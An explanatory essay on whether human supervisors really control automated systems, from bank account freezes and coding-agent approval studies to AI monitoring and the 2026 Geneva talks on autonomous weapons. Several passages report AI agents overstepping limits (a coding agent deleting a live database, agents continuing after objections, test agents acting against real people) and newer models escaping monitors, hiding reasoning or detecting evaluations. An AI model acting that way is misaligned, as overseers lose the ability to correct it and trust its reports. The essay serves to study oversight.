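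Green proposes "institutional oversight." An agency would have to make a written case for using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the person overseeing it can do what the agency expects. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not start using the algorithm without approval. This is a form of design-level control, though it could still lead to a rule that someone approves every decision, if the evidence showed that such a rule worked.

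### Agents that ask permission

AI agents carry out tasks by editing files and running commands, and many ask the user for approval before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

If 97% of requests are harmless, a careful person will approve 97% of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. They may think harder about a plan than about a single command, or plans may be wrong more often.

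Planting a bad request is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had seen 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check the default. Its testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. Their low stakes could explain why they refused few actions throughout, but less easily why the refusal rate fell from 17% to 5%. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

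A similar decline may occur over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues suspect habit, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more and less to comment on.

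The best recent evidence for individual approval comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In this experiment, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. A second group decided only on the ten actions an automated check passed to them, which included all seven, and blocked 53.9%. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who decided on every action.

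The third group set few firm limits, so its result doesn't clearly count against setting limits in advance. For 114 of their 140 rules they chose "ask me", which sent the decision back to them during the day. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. The comparison is imperfect, since people who had chosen "never" weren't asked. But the third group faced only about 11 requests each, rather than 18, and this evidently didn't make them stricter.

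Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, probably in part because their task was easier. More than a third of the actions they saw were out of bounds, each action came with a plain-language description, and they had no other work to do. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many routine ones while trying to write code. If 20 of the bank's 1,000 freezes are mistaken, the officer's task is closer to the testers'. Yan's participants spent only about eight seconds on each decision, and at that speed the officer would get through all 1,000 freezes in a little over two hours.

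Sometimes a user can't judge an approval request because it doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how risky either practice is.

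Attackers could exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that approval of individual actions is "already showing strain". It cites work by Google DeepMind, which anticipates attacks designed to wear users down with requests or to show them harmless-looking summaries. A gang of thieves could trigger hundreds of false alarms at the bank before moving the money they want.

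### From approving to interrupting

Users who stop approving each action don't necessarily stop paying attention. An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. The interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%, according to a summary on the wiki jc-aiwiki. The Singapore document concludes from this that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing.

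Developers report that they don't examine every request with equal care. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those asked, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. But 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents, and 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, and reviewed it afterwards.

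So when people can choose, many move from something like version A towards a mixture of B and C. The data don't show that this makes them safer. Users who have switched off approval requests no longer get the chance to refuse a bad step and have to interrupt instead, so some increase in interruptions would follow automatically. A user may also interrupt because the agent is wasting time, not because it is about to do harm. People who persist for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Claude Code originally asked for approval by default, so some of the change may just be users adjusting a setting to suit themselves. This last caveat appears in the study's text, as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

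A direct test would be to plant the same dangerous command in sessions with and without approval requests and count how many users stop it in time. Even a good result would need careful interpretation, because a supervisor's attention may fade too. Developers who switch approval requests off are also often risking their own files, while a bank officer who did so would be risking the money of customers who had no say in it.

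### Fewer actions, or better reviews

People who require a human judgment on each decision can accept most of these findings and still deny that they support dropping approval. If an officer clicks through 1,000 freezes, these people can still argue that the bank has given one person too many and owes each customer a judgment. The bank could raise the fraud score that triggers a proposed freeze until the software proposes only 100 a day, which would give the officer five minutes for each in the same 8 hours and 20 minutes. Or the bank could keep all 1,000 and hire more officers.

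With a higher threshold, some thieves get away, and with more officers, the bank pays more wages. Defenders of per-decision judgment have to accept that a system may take only as many consequential actions as people have time to judge. That demand is coherent, and a bank may be able to meet it, but missile defence leaves little time to judge each action.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend that developers and employers redesign the work around the reviewer. Developers should build in pauses and help users catch up when they lose track of what the agent is doing. Employers should rotate reviewers, train them to notice their own fatigue, and have them practise skills that fade with automation. This is a position paper that draws on earlier research but does not test the measures together. Users may also resist the pauses. One developer interviewed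 by Salerno and colleagues complained that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

One narrower remedy researchers have tested is to have people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that this reduces over-reliance. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* had made their own estimates first and rarely switched, though the 7% figure does not come from a comparison with experts who hadn't. The bank would find this remedy hard to copy because its officer sees only accounts the software has flagged, and so knows the software's result before opening the file. To hide that result, the bank would have to mix in accounts the software had not flagged, which would give the officer still more files to read.

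Splitting the question into smaller parts may also help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions that an AI model was unsure about, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the model's top two answers made people more accurate when the model was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. This difference did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. The bank could ask the officer whether the same sender had paid the student in earlier months, without showing the fraud score.

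Showing the machine's reasons is a less dependable remedy. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues (described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who checked facts relied too much on an AI's verdict when they saw it with its evidence and reasoning. Showing them two contrasting verdicts, each with its own argument, seemed to reduce the problem. *Trusting the Tool* adds that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make the answer easy to check. A link to 24 identical monthly payments would therefore help the officer more than a paragraph about why foreign transfers are suspicious.

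Approval is also more useful in some jobs than in others. In the review of over a hundred studies that Wilson and colleagues cite, combining people with AI improved performance where the AI was no better than the people. If the officer is better than the software at recognising students' allowances but worse at spotting stolen passwords, the bank gains most by sending the officer the students' cases.

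None of these experiments shows how many careful approvals a person can give in a day. The bank could estimate this using Anthropic's method, by adding a few accounts it knows to be innocent to the queue. If the officer refused to freeze most of them in the first two hours but froze nearly all of them after lunch, the bank would know roughly how many of the 1,000 approvals were real judgments.

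## When is a supervisor who seldom intervenes in control?

The officer in version B, who can veto any freeze within ten minutes, might go a month without using the veto. This is fine if the software made no mistakes that month and the officer would have stopped any it did make. But an ordinary month doesn't show whether the officer would have vetoed a bad freeze.

### What the officer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a person needs to reduce the risks of a system they oversee. The officer in version B could have any three of them but lack the fourth.

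The first is causal power, the officer's ability to change what happens. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to do something, such as a broken stop button. The bank's veto button might only send an objection to another department, which reads it the next morning, while the officer wrongly believes the freeze has been stopped.

The officer also needs to know enough about the situation to see when something is going wrong and which action would help. This knowledge can be incomplete. But if the screen shows only a fraud score and a balance, the officer can't tell a student with a monthly allowance from a thief, so a working button is of little use.

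Self-control means being able to choose an action and follow through with it. An officer who has fallen ill lacks it, and a healthy officer on a dull shift may lack it too. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone whose job overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. They consider this a loss of self-control rather than a personal failing.

Finally, the officer must have fitting intentions, which here means wanting both to prevent wrongful freezes and to stop thieves. An extreme case of unfitting intentions is a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides it to keep people of colour out. But a bank could undermine an officer's intentions just by requiring a form for every veto. Sterz and colleagues note that having to justify themselves can make people more attentive but can also discourage them from overriding.

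On their account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so blaming an officer with a useless screen would create another moral crumple zone. They don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the job. A factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions tool may need only staff who can disregard its advice.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) further divides the knowledge condition into whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer detects it, and whether the overseer interprets it correctly. The student's payment history might be missing from the screen, hard to find among 20 other fields, or visible but mistaken for money laundering. The bank would need to add data in the first case, redesign the screen in the second and train the officer in the third. The paper divides the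 ability to intervene into whether the person is able to act and whether a suitable action is feasible at that moment.

Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An alert officer watching flawless software would meet all of Sterz's conditions but prevent no harm. It therefore seems reasonable to use Sterz's conditions to decide whether somebody is in control, and the reduction in harm to decide whether the officer's job is worth paying for.

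Even a perfect officer would miss some mistakes, such as freezing students' accounts too often, because they show up only across many cases. Gaube and colleagues therefore want other people to watch the system over days or weeks, and compliance staff to enforce legal duties. But when they tried their method on a hiring system, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other.

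### Ten minutes or six seconds

A veto is useful only if the supervisor can notice a problem, understand it, decide and intervene before the action becomes irreversible. Suppose the officer needs one minute to notice a suspicious freeze, five to read the file, 30 seconds to decide and ten seconds to press the button. The total is 6 minutes and 40 seconds, well within the ten-minute window.

But the software proposes a freeze every 30 seconds, so 13 more countdowns start while the officer deals with this one. If two suspicious freezes arrive together, the officer finishes the second after 13 minutes and 20 seconds, which is too late. In a working day of 8 hours and 20 minutes, the officer can examine only 75 of the 1,000 freezes, so something has to pick which ones. Sterz and colleagues suggest tools that select cases for review. These would help, but if the tool passes on only 60% of the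 mistakes, the officer can't catch more than 60%.

The bank could lengthen the window to an hour, but that would also give thieves another 50 minutes. It can lift a freeze at any time; the lasting harm comes when a rent payment fails, perhaps at midnight. A customer phone line staffed until then might prevent more harm than the veto.

In air defence, an operator may have too little time to intervene. Suppose an automatic gun on a ship detects a fast object and fires six seconds later. The operator takes one second to notice the alert, four to read the display, one to decide and half a second to press the button. That adds up to six and a half seconds, by which time the gun has already fired. Even an operator who was a second quicker would have had no time to radio the object and find out whether it was a friendly aircraft.

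Sterz and colleagues accept that a split-second reaction can be a real decision, as when someone sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button. That works because the danger is obvious and stopping the robot is safe. But stopping a ship's gun might let a missile hit the ship, so the operator must first identify the target.

The operator still has some control over the gun. They can switch it to a mode that requires approval while friendly aircraft are due, or turn it off after one mistaken shot to protect the next aircraft. So a human can supervise the gun over the course of an hour without supervising any particular shot.

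Failures of timing also occur with AI agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 incidents by what went wrong between the user and the agent. In 60 of them, the chance to intervene had passed before anyone could use it. In another 42, an intervention or a handover to a person failed. In 25 of these, the agent carried on after the user objected, and in the other 17, people tried to interrupt it but could not regain control. More time would not have helped these users, because they lacked causal power. A collection of incidents can't show how often supervisors succeed, since nobody reports an accident that a user prevented.

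### Watching for hours

The calculations above assume that an officer is as quick at four o'clock as at nine. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews some 75 years of experiments that suggest otherwise, beginning with Mackworth's in 1948. Mackworth had people watch or listen for occasional brief signals, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, so a bank gains little by reminding its officers to stay alert.

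People also react more slowly the longer they keep watch, so the time condition must allow longer for noticing a problem. In one experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both the slowing and the missed signals. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a systematic review, lists slower responses while automation handles routine tasks among air traffic controllers' typical lapses of attention.

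Psychologists still disagree about the cause of this decline. People may become worse at telling signals from everything else, demand stronger evidence before responding, or stop looking for a while. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and its explanation an unsolved problem. One proposal is that people begin by overestimating how common the signals are, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. An officer who has watched 3,000 correct freezes has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and misses the rare mistake because of that expectation.

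Many of these experiments used very simple signals, such as a brief pause in a clock hand's movement, and Klein and Feltmate admit that much of the research seems unrealistic. A bank officer reads varied files and may tire more slowly, or perhaps faster. The experiments show that attention fades, but the bank can't use them to decide when to schedule breaks.

Supervisors can also miss problems while paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected what the agents produced, yet they never generated the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Breaks would not have fixed this, because they were already actively checking the work. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found the defects far more often on some tasks than on others, so a bank can't find out how well its officers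 are doing by asking them how sure they feel.

### What a silent record proves

An auditor might look at the log of vetoes instead. Suppose the log covers 2,000 freezes and contains no vetoes. What the auditor can conclude about the officer depends on how often the software makes mistakes.

If the software wrongly freezes one account in 200, the bank should expect ten mistakes in 2,000 freezes. An officer who catches 80% of mistakes has a 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004 probability of vetoing any given freeze. The chance that this officer vetoes none of the 2,000 is 0.996 to the power of 2,000, or about 0.03%, whereas an officer who is asleep would certainly veto none. A record with no vetoes is therefore strong evidence that the officer isn't catching 80% of the mistakes, unless the software is better than the bank believes.

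With much rarer mistakes, the same record is nearly worthless:

| Share of freezes that are mistaken | Mistakes expected in 2,000 freezes | Chance of no vetoes from an officer who catches 80% | Chance of no vetoes from an officer who is asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 10 | 0.03% | 100% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 | 45% | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 | 98% | 100% |

Suppose an auditor initially thinks it equally likely that the officer is asleep or is awake and catching 80% of mistakes. If the software makes one mistake in 100,000 decisions, the silent record lowers the auditor's confidence that the officer is awake only from 50% to 49.6%. The more reliable the software, the less an auditor can learn about the supervisor from a lack of interventions, which is a problem for people who defend supervision by pointing to how seldom anyone has to intervene.

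A record with some vetoes is also ambiguous. Eight justified vetoes could mean that the officer caught eight mistakes out of ten, or eight out of 80. To tell which, the bank has to carefully review the freezes that the officer let through and count the mistakes among them. A random sample would do for common mistakes, but for mistakes as rare as one in 100,000, reviewers would have to read an enormous number of files to find any.

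### Planted mistakes

Planting mistakes, as Anthropic did with its testers, is quicker. The bank could secretly mix 50 freezes of invented innocent customers among the real freezes over several weeks. In version B, this tests all the conditions at once, because a planted mistake counts as caught only if the officer notices it, understands it, chooses to act, and presses a button that really cancels the freeze.

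Suppose the officer catches 40 of the 50 planted mistakes. The best estimate of the officer's catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. (If the bank ran many such tests, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the officer's true rate.) So the officer may be missing anywhere from one mistake in nine to one in three. With 200 planted mistakes and 160 caught, the interval would narrow to about 74% to 85%. The calculation assumes that each catch or miss is independent of the others, which would be wrong if, say, the officer missed ten in a row during one bad afternoon.

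A test that makes mistakes more common may make the officer look better at spotting them than usual. In a 1960s experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. The researchers varied how often this happened, from 2% of rows to 36%. When larger disks were more common, people spotted a greater share of them, but also raised more false alarms.

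At an error rate of one in 200, the officer normally sees five mistakes a day. Planting all 50 in one day would raise that to 55, while spreading them over ten days would raise it only to ten. At an error rate of one in 100,000, a real mistake appears about every 100 days, so planting even one a day would change the job completely.

The bank could avoid this by running the test continuously. The officer would then always work at the same rate as when the bank measured them, and could receive regular feedback, which helped Mackworth's participants. But the officer would spend some time on invented customers, and may learn to recognise them. The bank can also plant only the kinds of mistake it has thought of, so a good score is weak evidence of how the officer would handle a new kind.

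Gaube and colleagues warn that standard evaluation methods may not be enough for something as complex as oversight. A planted-mistake test is still much better evidence than a log without vetoes or the officer's own confidence. There is little reason to believe a bank that says its supervisor is in control if it has never run such a test.

### Agents too fast to watch

An AI agent can take hundreds of steps while a person reads about one of them. Li and colleagues calculate how many steps such an agent may take between checks. Let *p* be the lowest probability that a step is correct, given that all the steps before it were. The probability that a run of *L* steps is entirely correct is then at least *p* to the power *L*. To keep this lower bound from falling below a target *t*, the agent may take at most ln *t* / ln *p* steps between checks, rounded down.

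If each step is 95% reliable and the target is a 50% chance of no errors between checks, someone has to check every 13 steps. Raising that lax target to 90% means checking every two steps, and even an agent whose steps are 99% reliable would need a check every ten. If that agent takes one step a second, it needs a check every ten seconds, and no person can keep up. Li and colleagues add that, whatever the spacing, a check must come before any irreversible action. They mention a coding agent made by Replit that deleted a live database without authorisation during a period when changes were forbidden.

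Either other software has to do the checking, or people have to rely on limits they set in advance, as in version C. Baum and Laux think such limits may still work where agents act too fast, too obscurely or on too large a scale for anyone to correct them live. The Replit case suggests that these limits need to take away the agent's access, because a limit that holds only if the agent obeys it is much weaker. The Replit agent had been told to leave things alone, but it still had the access it needed to delete the database.

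Even when a system stays within its limits, those limits may not cover every situation. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes a "rule blind zone", which a system enters when conditions go beyond its preset rules and require a person's flexible judgment. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an example from its own tests in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had given AI agents internet access for a test of their hacking skills, because real attackers have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real people, well beyond their task. The limits allowed internet access but did not account for this use of it.

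The institute paused its riskiest tests. Before resuming most of its work, it tightened the controls on internet access, but it also added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests, so it evidently didn't think better limits were enough. Verma (2026) argues more generally, in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, that people cannot contain what they cannot see. According to Verma, AI companies quickly locked their systems down after several such incidents in the summer of 2026, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace.

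Some limits need less foresight than others. Suppose AI agents freeze accounts for the bank and start freezing the wages of a hospital's whole staff, the case that version C's limits on single accounts missed. If the bank normally freezes about 120 accounts an hour and has capped the agents at 200, they must stop there, whatever the reason for the surge. If they must then wait for a person, an officer learns of the surge within the hour. The two-day limit on each freeze would also help, without anyone having predicted the mistake. During a real wave of thefts, though, the cap would hold the agents back until the officer answered.

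None of this catches an agent that makes slow, unusual mistakes below the cap. For those, somebody or something still has to watch.

### What a supervisor can still see

Another AI model usually monitors the agent by reading its actions and written reasoning, and raises an alarm when needed. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that such monitoring can trigger an automatic safeguard or a review by a person. The human supervisor then knows mostly what the monitor passes on, so whether the supervisor meets Sterz's knowledge condition depends on how well the monitor can detect what the agent is doing.

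AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises a report from earlier in 2026, in which the institute listed four things an overseer can observe: a model's internal computations, its written reasoning, its actions, and its messages to other agents. The institute found that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, but only because of features that future systems may lack, such as reasoning in readable text. Experts it interviewed disagreed about whether watching actions alone would be enough to prevent harm.

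AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that some of those features were already weakening by December. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), newer models can solve harder problems without writing down any working, and are better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to. It also reports that, when a monitor saw only their actions, they escaped unnoticed from a weakly protected test environment considerably more often than earlier models.

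The escape tests don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because they used one model with its safeguards switched off, and the model often refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. A supervisor can therefore rely on monitoring more to catch an elaborate fraud than a single inconspicuous step.

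Testing the agents beforehand has become less informative too. In one set of tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in actual use, so limits based on its test results may be too loose.

Li and colleagues identify a problem that a cleverer monitor would not solve. If an agent's record looks the same whether or not something went wrong, nobody can tell from the record alone. Their example is a reference in a scientific paper, which looks equally convincing whether or not the cited work exists, so a reader has to search for the work to find out. At the bank, an agent might log that it had confirmed a customer's identity before freezing the account. The officer could not tell from the log whether this was true, and would do better to telephone a few of the customers.

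## What did governments agree about human judgment over autonomous weapons in 2026?

On 4 September 2026, government experts in Geneva agreed that armies need "control and human judgment" to use autonomous weapons lawfully. They did not settle when a person must exercise that judgment, or how much a person must be able to do once the weapon is running. According to EJIL: Talk!, their report, which is not a treaty, sets out elements of a possible instrument, and the experts deliberately left open whether that instrument would be legally binding.

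The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and decides by consensus, so a single government can hold up the whole text. The group had worked from a December 2025 draft that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with the caveat that no part had consensus until every part did. "Context-appropriate" let the amount of human involvement vary with the weapon and the situation, as the American phrase "appropriate levels" does. Even so, the United States, which prefers "judgment" to "control", consistently opposed the draft's phrase as a fixed formula, according to the Lieber Institute. Several other governments wanted either that phrase or "meaningful human control" to apply at every stage of a weapon's life.

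In the last week of talks, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed new wording for paragraphs 35 to 38 of the draft, which covered human judgment. An unofficial, automatic United Nations (2026) transcript records much of the debate that followed, though it garbles some words. The paragraphs changed again before the experts adopted their report, so the wording debated that day is not the agreed text. The debate still shows what each government thought it was accepting or refusing.

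### Moving the word "human"

The chair proposed replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". "Human" naturally describes both nouns in the old wording but only "judgment" in the new one, so the control might not be human.

Israel supported the change because the old phrase might suggest that people must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. It said people can also exercise judgment through the weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom supported the change because its diplomats feared that a narrow focus on one person at one moment would miss some of the many controls, over both people and equipment, that armies use to keep their operations lawful.

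Pakistan answered that people exercise all of these controls, since they set the area, the duration and the type of target, and can still switch the weapon off. It warned that if the text mentioned only "control", somebody might take it to mean that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise recommended attaching "human" to both words.

Tim McFarland defended autonomous weapons by claiming that autonomous control is human control, because people write the software. Pakistan used a similar argument to defend stricter wording. If both are right that all control comes from people, adding "human" should change nothing. Israel resisted the word because it expected readers to picture a person controlling the weapon in real time, so the dispute was mostly about when people exercise control.

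Norway wanted the text to focus on human control and called even the old phrase a major concession, but it was willing to accept the new word order if the surrounding paragraphs kept the substance. Japan agreed with a group of African states that judgment comes first and guides control, but still supported putting "control" first in the phrase.

### After the weapon is switched on

The chair's draft of paragraph 36 said people could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from an attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with international humanitarian law. Governments objected to that phrase for opposing reasons.

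Israel thought the chair's wording might require a human determination for each use of a weapon, which it said the law does not require. It wanted the sentence to require only that the use of the weapon will comply with the law, leaving open how an army ensures this. Norway and Pakistan thought the wording required too little, because a determination made before activation would always be enough. Pakistan argued that a government could satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith that a weapon would behave lawfully, even if it had no means of restraining the weapon afterwards.

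Ireland had proposed an alternative version that explicitly said constant direct human control is unnecessary. Whatever form their control took, people would still have to make the judgments that the law requires and "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation.

Singapore objected that Ireland's wording seemed to require constant control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. In air defence, for example, threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to have time to intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that the wording meant only that if the law requires somebody to make a judgment at a certain moment, that person must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment.

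The ship's gun that fires within six seconds fails if the crew must be able to act on a fresh judgment during every engagement. Norway's interpretation allows the crew to judge beforehand that anything approaching so fast, in that place and on that day, is almost certainly a missile. The gun then passes if they can also switch it off when that judgment no longer holds.

Norway based its position on article 57 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians. It accepted that a human judgment before the weapon is activated is sometimes enough. But because circumstances can change during an attack, it proposed adding to Ireland's text a requirement that people be able to act on a reassessment.

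Norway's position would be a problem for a weapon that nobody can contact after launch. Suppose the drone sent to destroy ten tanks in an empty field has no radio link, and its commander learns that the crews are surrendering. The commander knows that the attack should stop but can't stop it. An artillery shell can't be recalled either, but it lands soon after firing, so the facts have less time to change. Norway's position therefore affects weapons that search for a long time much more than those that strike at once.

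Pakistan thought the governments were closer than they appeared. It recalled that the United States had itself suggested that people should give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. The governments differed over what "giving effect" requires. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. The commander of the drone may have taken great care by studying the test results, the photographs and the weather, but without a radio link the commander lacks the capacity to stop it. If the law required only care, this commander would have complied regardless of what the drone did next.

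Capacity in this sense is close to what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. It is hard to guarantee in war because enemies jam radio links. An army could build the drone to break off its attack whenever it loses contact, but then the enemy could defeat the attack by jamming the link. If the army let the drone continue instead, it would lose the capacity just when it might matter. Under Ireland's wording, governments would have had to choose between these risks, which may be one reason some preferred to leave it out.

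### Controlling a weapon or its effects

The International Committee of the Red Cross told the meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. To control the effects, it said, people must be able to anticipate, direct and limit them. The Red Cross said that this requirement followed from existing rules and was not a new standard. By its account, Switzerland, Ireland and France had made similar points that morning.

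The commander who sends a drone to an empty field for ten minutes limits its effects without steering it, so this standard supports the view that limits set beforehand can amount to control. However, it doesn't support relying on a weapon's general test record. Tests might show that a drone rarely mistakes a tractor for a tank, but they can't show whether there is a clinic next to the tank it will find this afternoon.

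How strict this standard is depends on what counts as one attack. The Red Cross counts every strike as a separate attack, so it expects the commander to anticipate the effects of each one. A government that treats the whole mission as one attack could agree to the same requirement of control over effects in a specific attack, but expect the commander to anticipate only the mission's overall effects. The two could then disagree about whether this commander had the required control.

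Some uses would fail either test. In a working paper for the same session, the ICRC (2026) supported a draft prohibition on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Singapore wanted to keep the word "anticipated" in paragraph 36 because the law judges people by what they could expect beforehand and does not require perfect prediction. Canada suggested referring to effects that people can "reasonably" anticipate. Both proposals would protect a commander whose sensible forecast turned out wrong, but not one who launched a weapon without knowing what it was likely to hit.

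The Red Cross also shared New Zealand's concern that the chair's sentence covered only the determination that an attack would be lawful, and not the steps needed to keep it lawful. A commander who concludes that an attack will be lawful only if the drone stays out of the village must then keep it out.

### A minimum or a menu

Draft paragraph 38 listed practical measures for applying these ideas. They included limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area, an assurance that only a person could change its targets or mission, and a way to deactivate it. Governments disagreed about whether an army would have to take all of these measures.

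The Red Cross said all the listed measures were necessary for every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary. It pointed out that the list was already undemanding, since it set no maximum area or time and some entries required only that a user be able to impose a limit. Canada did not regard the measures as obligations that must all be met together. Israel wanted the list to say that control "can include, where appropriate" these measures. Bangladesh feared that words like "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional.

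Norway praised the chair's opening line for the paragraph as "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan would have preferred an obligation but was prepared to keep the line for the same reason. Such wording helps diplomats reach consensus, but a commander can't tell from it whether they may launch a drone that nobody can deactivate.

Even if the list had been mandatory, it would have required much less than a human judgment on each strike. For example, the six-hour order to attack armoured vehicles anywhere in 25 square kilometres would satisfy the part of the list about targets, area and duration. The text would exclude that order only if it set numerical limits or required the commander to know what is inside the area.

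A limit on the number of engagements could have come closer to requiring human judgment on each decision. The December draft contained such a limit, but the chair's proposal mentioned only the broader "scale of operation". Norway, Nigeria and the Red Cross asked him to restore the limit. Norway explained that a weapon could stop after a certain number of strikes and wait for a person to authorise more, which would keep it in line with the commander's intent. A limit of one would require a new human decision after every strike, but a limit of 100 would hardly matter for a drone carrying six missiles.

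Israel also objected to the rule that only a person could authorise changes to a weapon's mission. It argued that a system might lawfully update itself within preset limits without a person's involvement at that moment, and it wanted to forbid only changes that would violate the law. Under the original rule, a drone could not move its own search area to follow retreating tanks. Israel's version would allow this unless the new area made the attack unlawful, which the drone might have to assess without a person.

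### The report of 4 September

The adopted report kept the new word order. Presenting it the following week, the chair described a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict. He said the report also specified how people exercise that control and judgment and listed relevant measures, according to another automatic United Nations transcript. Elsewhere, the report requires that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect from it in different circumstances.

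The phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict" resembles a compromise the United States offered during the debate. Israel wanted to mention only humanitarian law, while Pakistan and Bangladesh wanted a wider reference covering matters such as state responsibility. Norway thought the American phrase meant much the same as the wider reference.

The chair recorded that whether a weapon counts as autonomous under the report depends on what it can do, not on what it was designed for. A gun that can fire by itself would therefore seem to count as autonomous even while its crew keeps it in a mode that requires their approval.

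The description also covers weapons and other components that merely operate together, whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that this could include loose networks, where one sensor might find a possible target, a separate program confirm it and a third machine attack it. The combination could change from one attack to the next. That makes human judgment harder, because a commander may not know in advance which components will choose the target or how reliably they work together.

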